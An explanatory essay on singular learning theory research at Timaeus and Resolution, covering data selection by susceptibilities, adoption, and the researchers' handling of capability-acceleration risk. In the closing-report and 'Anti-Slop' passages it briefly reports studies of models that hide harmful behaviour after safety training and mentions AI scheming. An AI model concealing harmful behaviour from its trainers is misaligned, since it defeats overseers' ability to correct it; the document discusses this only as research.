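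Fan and colleagues have already shown how to select data during training without SLT. Their method scores each example by how much it should reduce the validation loss in the next step, so it could undervalue data that help to build a structure whose benefits come later. In the small language model, for instance, the heads that attend to the previous token formed before the induction circuit began to improve predictions. If susceptibilities can identify the data that build such early parts, they could help to select examples that next-step scoring might undervalue.

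In the particle experiment, the sign of the susceptibility showed when extra collisions would stop raising the attention heads' loss and start lowering it. A developer could try using this as a timing signal, holding back difficult collisions until the sign changes. But a model might need difficult examples before it can benefit from them, so a higher loss at first doesn't prove that they are a waste of training.

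A fair experiment could use the induction circuit to test whether timing matters. Researchers would give every model the same total extra weight on repeated sequences, but apply it early, late, evenly, or only while the circuit was forming. They would then compare the models' losses on ordinary text, counting the compute used for measurements, and should include next-step selection in the comparison. If good timing helped, they would still need to check whether a fixed schedule copied from an earlier run worked just as well, since that would take much less compute than measuring susceptibilities in every run.

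### Who uses these methods?

Public research bodies have shown the clearest interest from outside the founding group. The AI Security Institute funded the compression study, and Lau, one of the study's two lead authors, worked at the institute. In its progress report on 2024, Timaeus also described a joint project to find out whether a model's success on a test came from memorising answers or from a more general ability. This is a safety application, but it could also help developers judge whether a benchmark score is misleading.

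CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported Hitchcock's doctoral research and provided the computers for the experiments on physical data. Two coauthors also worked at CSIRO. The project shows interest from scientists who want to train models of physical systems, but it isn't independent of the founding group, because Hitchcock has since joined Resolution. University researchers have also contributed to much of the work, often with Timaeus. Funding and joint papers show that others find the ideas promising, but not that anyone relies on the methods to run training.

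Timaeus says its mission includes outreach to "scaling labs", the companies building the largest models, but its report does not name one that uses SLT in training. Wang and colleagues write that industry still deals with biased reward models mainly by collecting and selecting preference data, and they present patterning as something developers could add to that process.

This is weak evidence that no company uses the methods, because companies keep most of their training methods private. Even muP's role in GPT-4 is uncertain. A company could be estimating LLCs or reweighting data with susceptibilities without disclosing it, but the secrecy isn't evidence that any company is. Better evidence of adoption would be a developer's technical report that describes a decision based on one of these measurements, or software for a production training run that includes them.

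## What have the researchers behind this work said about the risk of speeding up AI?

No company is known to use SLT in training its models, but the theory's developers have acknowledged since 2023 that it could help companies build stronger AI sooner. Most of their statements about this risk are brief remarks in funding proposals and announcements. Murfet gave the fullest account in a 2024 interview, explaining why he thought the work was worth the risk and what would make him reconsider.

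### Promises made in 2023

Murfet came to AI safety from pure mathematics. He told AXRP that he had read Norbert Wiener's early warnings about controlling machines but hadn't thought the problem was urgent, because AI didn't work. Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later co-wrote the plan for developmental interpretability, emailed him to ask what SLT had to do with alignment. By then Murfet was struggling to stay motivated as a mathematician, because he expected machines to do the same work in seconds for a few cents.

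In the summer of 2023, the researchers applied for funding for a six-month test of developmental interpretability. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four donors gave about $143,000 through its funding platform. In their application, the researchers acknowledged that their work, like other interpretability research, could inadvertently accelerate AI capabilities, but they declined to describe how. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less confident about the longer term, so they planned a confidential risk assessment and a fellowship for someone to work on it.

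When Timaeus launched that October, its founders repeated the warning and said they were seeking advice from other alignment researchers. They promised to set up institutional arrangements for managing the risk by the end of their current research sprint. They also saw a risk in recruiting scientists to alignment, since some might advance capabilities instead. But they argued that scientists would turn to AI anyway as its dangers became more visible, and that outreach could affect when those scientists started and what they worked on.

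One reader asked whether Timaeus would consider no longer publishing its work by default. Timaeus replied that it had no such default. It decided project by project whether to publish, and judged that its current projects posed no significant risk.

There appears to be no public description of the promised arrangements. Timaeus may have completed the confidential assessment, but outsiders can't tell who did it, what they concluded, or whether it ever stopped a paper from being published.

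By 2024 the default had changed, and Timaeus planned to publish in major conferences and journals, "subject to case-by-case considerations of capability risk". It set out this plan in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a proposal for four research projects, where it also acknowledged that others could misuse the research to accelerate capabilities and promised to assess each project's risk. Timaeus asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. Hoogland's closing report, posted in August 2026, describes the outcome of all four projects but mentions no risk assessment for any of them.

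The closing report also shows how hard such an assessment would be. One project studied why safety training can teach a model to hide a harmful behaviour instead of removing it, possibly because hiding it is the simpler change. According to Hoogland, its applied side continued in the work on patterning. A reviewer in 2024 would have seen a plan to study deception and might not have foreseen a general method for choosing training data. Reviewers would have to look again before publication to catch a change like that.

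### Murfet's two cases

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put the objection to Murfet in May 2024. He said a better theory of deep learning would probably have many uses, and if it helped people build dangerous AI as much as it helped them make AI safe, then perhaps anyone worried about AI should not work on it.

Murfet answered that the risk depends on whether progress in AI needs deep theory. If companies can reach dangerous levels of capability without it, they will get there whether or not anyone studies SLT, so the research adds little danger.

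Murfet thought the main way SLT could do harm was by helping developers overcome a plateau in AI progress. Current models might be unable to represent some kind of reasoning that people do, and fixing this might take a real insight into architecture, training or data. A theory of how data create structure in a network could supply that insight, which developers could use to design better architectures. If AI did hit a plateau and theory seemed likely to end it, he said, researchers would have to reassess the trade-off.

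Until then, he preferred to go ahead unless someone had a very strong argument against it. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have averted it by thinking hard for a few years.

Murfet said his estimate could look "extremely foolish just six months from now", because a single theoretical advance can suddenly explain many things, while researchers get about as much insight out of experiments as they put in. Timaeus prioritized research that it expected to help alignment enough to justify the risk, but Murfet had no systematic way of judging this.

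That uncertainty also complicates reviewing projects one at a time. If most of the danger comes from rare, large advances, a long series of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Filan pointed out that it also matters whether alignment needs theory, which gives four cases:

| | Capabilities need new theory | Capabilities don't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | Compare how much theory would speed up each | Theory is very valuable |
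| **Alignment doesn't need new theory** | Theory is harmful | Compare how much theory would speed up each |

In the harmful case, Filan joked, one would want to erase linear algebra from the world.

Murfet thought the evidence favored the top right. He argued that progress in capabilities had needed essentially no theory, and that deep learning had succeeded "because it was, in some sense, easy", at least compared with the deep areas of mathematics and physics he had worked in. He suspected that alignment was a different kind of problem, so success with capabilities was no reason to expect similar methods to solve it.

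He bases this view on an argument by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain a vast range of data, and a model may learn them more deeply than the examples of good behaviour that developers add. In unfamiliar situations, the model's skills might then survive while its good behaviour breaks down. Murfet hoped that SLT could eventually measure how robust or fragile a model's structures are. Developers could use such a measurement to check whether safety training will last, but they could equally use it to check how reliably a model has learned to program.

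Filan questioned Murfet's account of the people who expect ordinary methods to solve alignment. He thought many of them believe the key to alignment is already in the data and developers only have to find a way to use it, rather than relying on past success with capabilities. If they are right, alignment may not need new theory, and the case for SLT is weaker. Murfet agreed that it would count against his view if companies' experiments were solving the core problems of alignment while capabilities were stuck. Theory might then be unnecessary for safety but still restart progress in capabilities.

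Murfet's more reassuring case, that companies will build dangerous AI anyway, doesn't address how soon they will build it, even though the risk Timaeus described in 2023 was acceleration. A theory can speed up AI even when progress hasn't stalled. muP and the corrected scaling laws arrived while AI was progressing quickly, and they still helped developers get more from their compute. Murfet's conclusion therefore depends on the gains from SLT being small compared with everything else driving progress. That is plausible so far, but it could change as the tools improve.

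### Is the theory useful enough to be dangerous?

Some critics doubt that SLT is useful enough to help either safety or capabilities. In a public discussion in 2024, one sceptic argued that ordinary experiments could have answered every practical question that SLT researchers had studied in trained models. For instance, they could find out when a small transformer learns a skill by testing it at each checkpoint. The sceptic thought that a better understanding of training would probably help safety more than capabilities, but that the case for more direct safety work was stronger.

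Adam Gleave of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI raised a related doubt in a comment on Timaeus' 2024 proposal. He praised the team, which he advised informally, but had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain less than people had hoped. His example was the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network with a much simpler model. So he wanted stronger evidence before he believed in SLT, though he expected Timaeus to change direction if the approach did not work.

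A defender of the programme replied that the early experiments were meant to test the theory, and that a well-tested theory supports far more conclusions than a collection of separate findings, but conceded that the work had not yet produced practical benefits. Another supporter argued that very few approaches could lead to strong statements about a model before it is fully trained. Such statements would matter if a model could be dangerous during testing, or even during training.

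The sceptic also said they would be persuaded by evidence that SLT notably improves predictions of how models behave. A company would want much the same evidence before adopting SLT, so the results that would best justify the research on safety grounds would also make it more attractive to developers.

A more sympathetic reviewer thought SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning if it could also explain how Bayesian learning relates to SGD and what is special about the architectures that work well, such as transformers. But someone who understood why transformers work so well might also be able to design something better, which is how Murfet thought SLT could end a stall.

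### "Alignment techniques are capability techniques"

Murfet and Filan treated alignment and capabilities as separate goals that a theory might serve to different degrees. In his September 2025 talk, Hoogland argued that the methods themselves are the same, and gave three examples:

| Training method | Data that build capabilities | Data that shape behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Text from the internet | Demonstrations of how to behave |
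| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers | Automatic checks of maths and code | Human preferences, through a reward model |
| Having a model revise its own training data | Maths and coding problems | A written set of moral principles |

Hoogland (2025) wrote in *SLT for AI Safety* that there was "essentially no difference" between alignment and capability methods apart from the choice of data. He summed this up with the mathematical symbol for a subset, meaning that every alignment method is also a capability method.

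He concluded in the talk that alignment means choosing the right data, and that researchers should learn to put "values and capabilities in systems rigorously in the way that we want". He hoped patterning would let developers specify a model's values, capabilities and goals much as physicists specify the properties of a new material. Control over capabilities is therefore one of the programme's stated aims.

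On this view, SLT researchers can't avoid the risk by staying away from methods that steer what a model learns, because such steering is the safety goal. A developer with enough control could keep a model from learning a dangerous skill or make its honesty harder to remove. Existing experiments point in this direction on a very small scale, because one method could either make the induction circuit form earlier or almost prevent it from forming.

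Whoever trains the model chooses the target of patterning. The target must be measurable, and developers have many tests of programming and mathematics but few good tests of honesty in unfamiliar situations. So even if patterning works equally well for capabilities and honesty, it will be easier to use for capabilities.

However, developers have more alternatives for improving a model's programming, such as adding more code to its training data or rewarding programs that pass automatic tests. They have fewer ways to control which of several rules a model learns when all of them fit the data, so patterning might offer the greatest advantage there. The results so far are closer to this second use. Patterning changed which style of answer a reward model preferred, but did not make the model more accurate overall.

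Wang and Murfet present patterning as a way to control how models generalise, and it could instil a skill as easily as a value. Neither the abstract and introduction of their January 2026 paper nor the abstract of the September paper by Wang and colleagues mentions capability risk. Timaeus or Resolution may have reviewed the risk privately before publishing, but these sections don't mention a review.

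### From Timaeus to Resolution

By early 2025, Timaeus had grown from four people to eight and had about $2.5 million for the year. In June 2026, Murfet, Hoogland and other Timaeus staff joined researchers from the AI Security Institute to launch Resolution, which they first called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, heads the research, and Timaeus has since merged into Resolution. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is the funder's largest for AI safety. It is over a thousand times the size of Timaeus's first grant, though only part of it will go to SLT.

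In its launch announcement, Resolution said it would publish "openly and at a fast pace, subject to dual-use review". Dual-use research could help as well as harm. The announcement does not name the reviewers or give criteria for withholding a result. Over three years, the policy has changed from deciding project by project, with no default, to publishing quickly unless a review finds a problem.

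Resolution plans to spend part of the grant on computing for AI reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but says it will do "no large training runs". It will therefore not build a frontier model itself. The risk is that other organisations will use its findings to build one.

The founders intend some of that use. They hope a better understanding of deep learning will soon improve how companies align their most advanced models, for example by changing the later stages of training. They chose to stay outside the companies partly so that they could speak out if they found only obstacles to alignment.

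Their plans to automate research may pose a larger risk than SLT itself. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments. The founders say this has become possible, citing the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. They are not confident that automated alignment research will succeed in time.

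The researchers expect theory to help because AI systems make mistakes that people can't always catch. If a result has to pass both mathematical analysis and an experiment, fewer errors get through, and each person can supervise more AI work. Companies could check their own research the same way, but they have less need to because they can often judge an idea for improving capabilities by training a small model and measuring the loss. Alignment researchers have no comparably simple measurement, so checking results against theory should help them more.

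The benefits of research judgment are harder to confine to alignment. The founders think current models are much worse than the best human researchers at deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They plan to bring experts together, give them many chances to exercise this judgment, and gather data that models can learn from. A model that learned to choose good alignment experiments might also choose good experiments for designing its successor.

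Some of Resolution's researchers share this concern. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen introduced five researchers who will work on a mathematical theory of minds. He wrote that when they decided to join, he worried that the focus on automation might lead Resolution to improve AI capabilities, leaving less time to make AI safe. His best guess was that Resolution would use existing models well and avoid research that might improve general-purpose capabilities.

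Gillen added that by joining, the team was not morally or technically endorsing Resolution's other work. He thinks delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical safety research, including his own. Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions of the subject. Gillen's reservations are about automation, and he doesn't mention SLT in them.

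Abram Demski, another member of the team, had earlier suggested in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that making AI more reliable at difficult research could help safety as well as capabilities. His suggestion rests on the possibility that disaster is most likely to come from "slop", AI work that looks good but is wrong, rather than from deliberate scheming. This supports Resolution's plan to improve models' judgment, but it doesn't settle whether safety or capabilities would benefit more.

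### Does Murfet's argument hold in 2026?

Murfet's argument depends on whether progress has stalled. Resolution's founders cite advances in coding and mathematics that suggest it hasn't, and they think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years.

This supports the more reassuring of the two cases, because companies are clearly not waiting for SLT. If progress sped up, any fixed improvement would also save less time. An SLT method that lowered the loss by as much as seven months of ordinary progress would save only one month if ordinary progress became seven times faster. That month might matter more, however, if alignment researchers had less time left.

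The evidence covers only coding and mathematics, and progress there may not carry over to every dangerous ability. It also doesn't show that new ideas have stopped mattering. Better training methods may account for some of the progress. If so, a useful theory could add to that progress even though no obstacle is holding it back.

AI that does research could also shorten the time between a theory and its use. When Murfet gave the interview, only a few specialists could apply SLT, and even they struggled with samplers that needed careful tuning. The tools are now impractical largely because of engineering problems. Sampler settings don't carry over between models, and measurements take more compute than training. AI agents could work on these problems by running many experiments. A company that would never have hired a team of SLT specialists might then quickly turn a published paper into a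 training tool.

Alignment researchers could use the same agents, and Coefficient Giving's grant is partly meant to let them compete, but the largest companies still have far more computing power. Keeping results secret might not help for long either, because AI systems that can turn the theory into a tool might also be able to rediscover it.

For now, Murfet's conclusion seems reasonable, because AI is advancing quickly without SLT and no published experiment has shown that SLT makes a large model cheaper to train or more capable. But a plateau is too narrow a condition for reconsidering the trade-off, since a useful method can speed up AI even when progress is already fast. A better condition would be the first convincing demonstration that an SLT method saves more compute than it uses in training a large model. Researchers could decide in advance what they would do with such a result,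 including whether to publish it.
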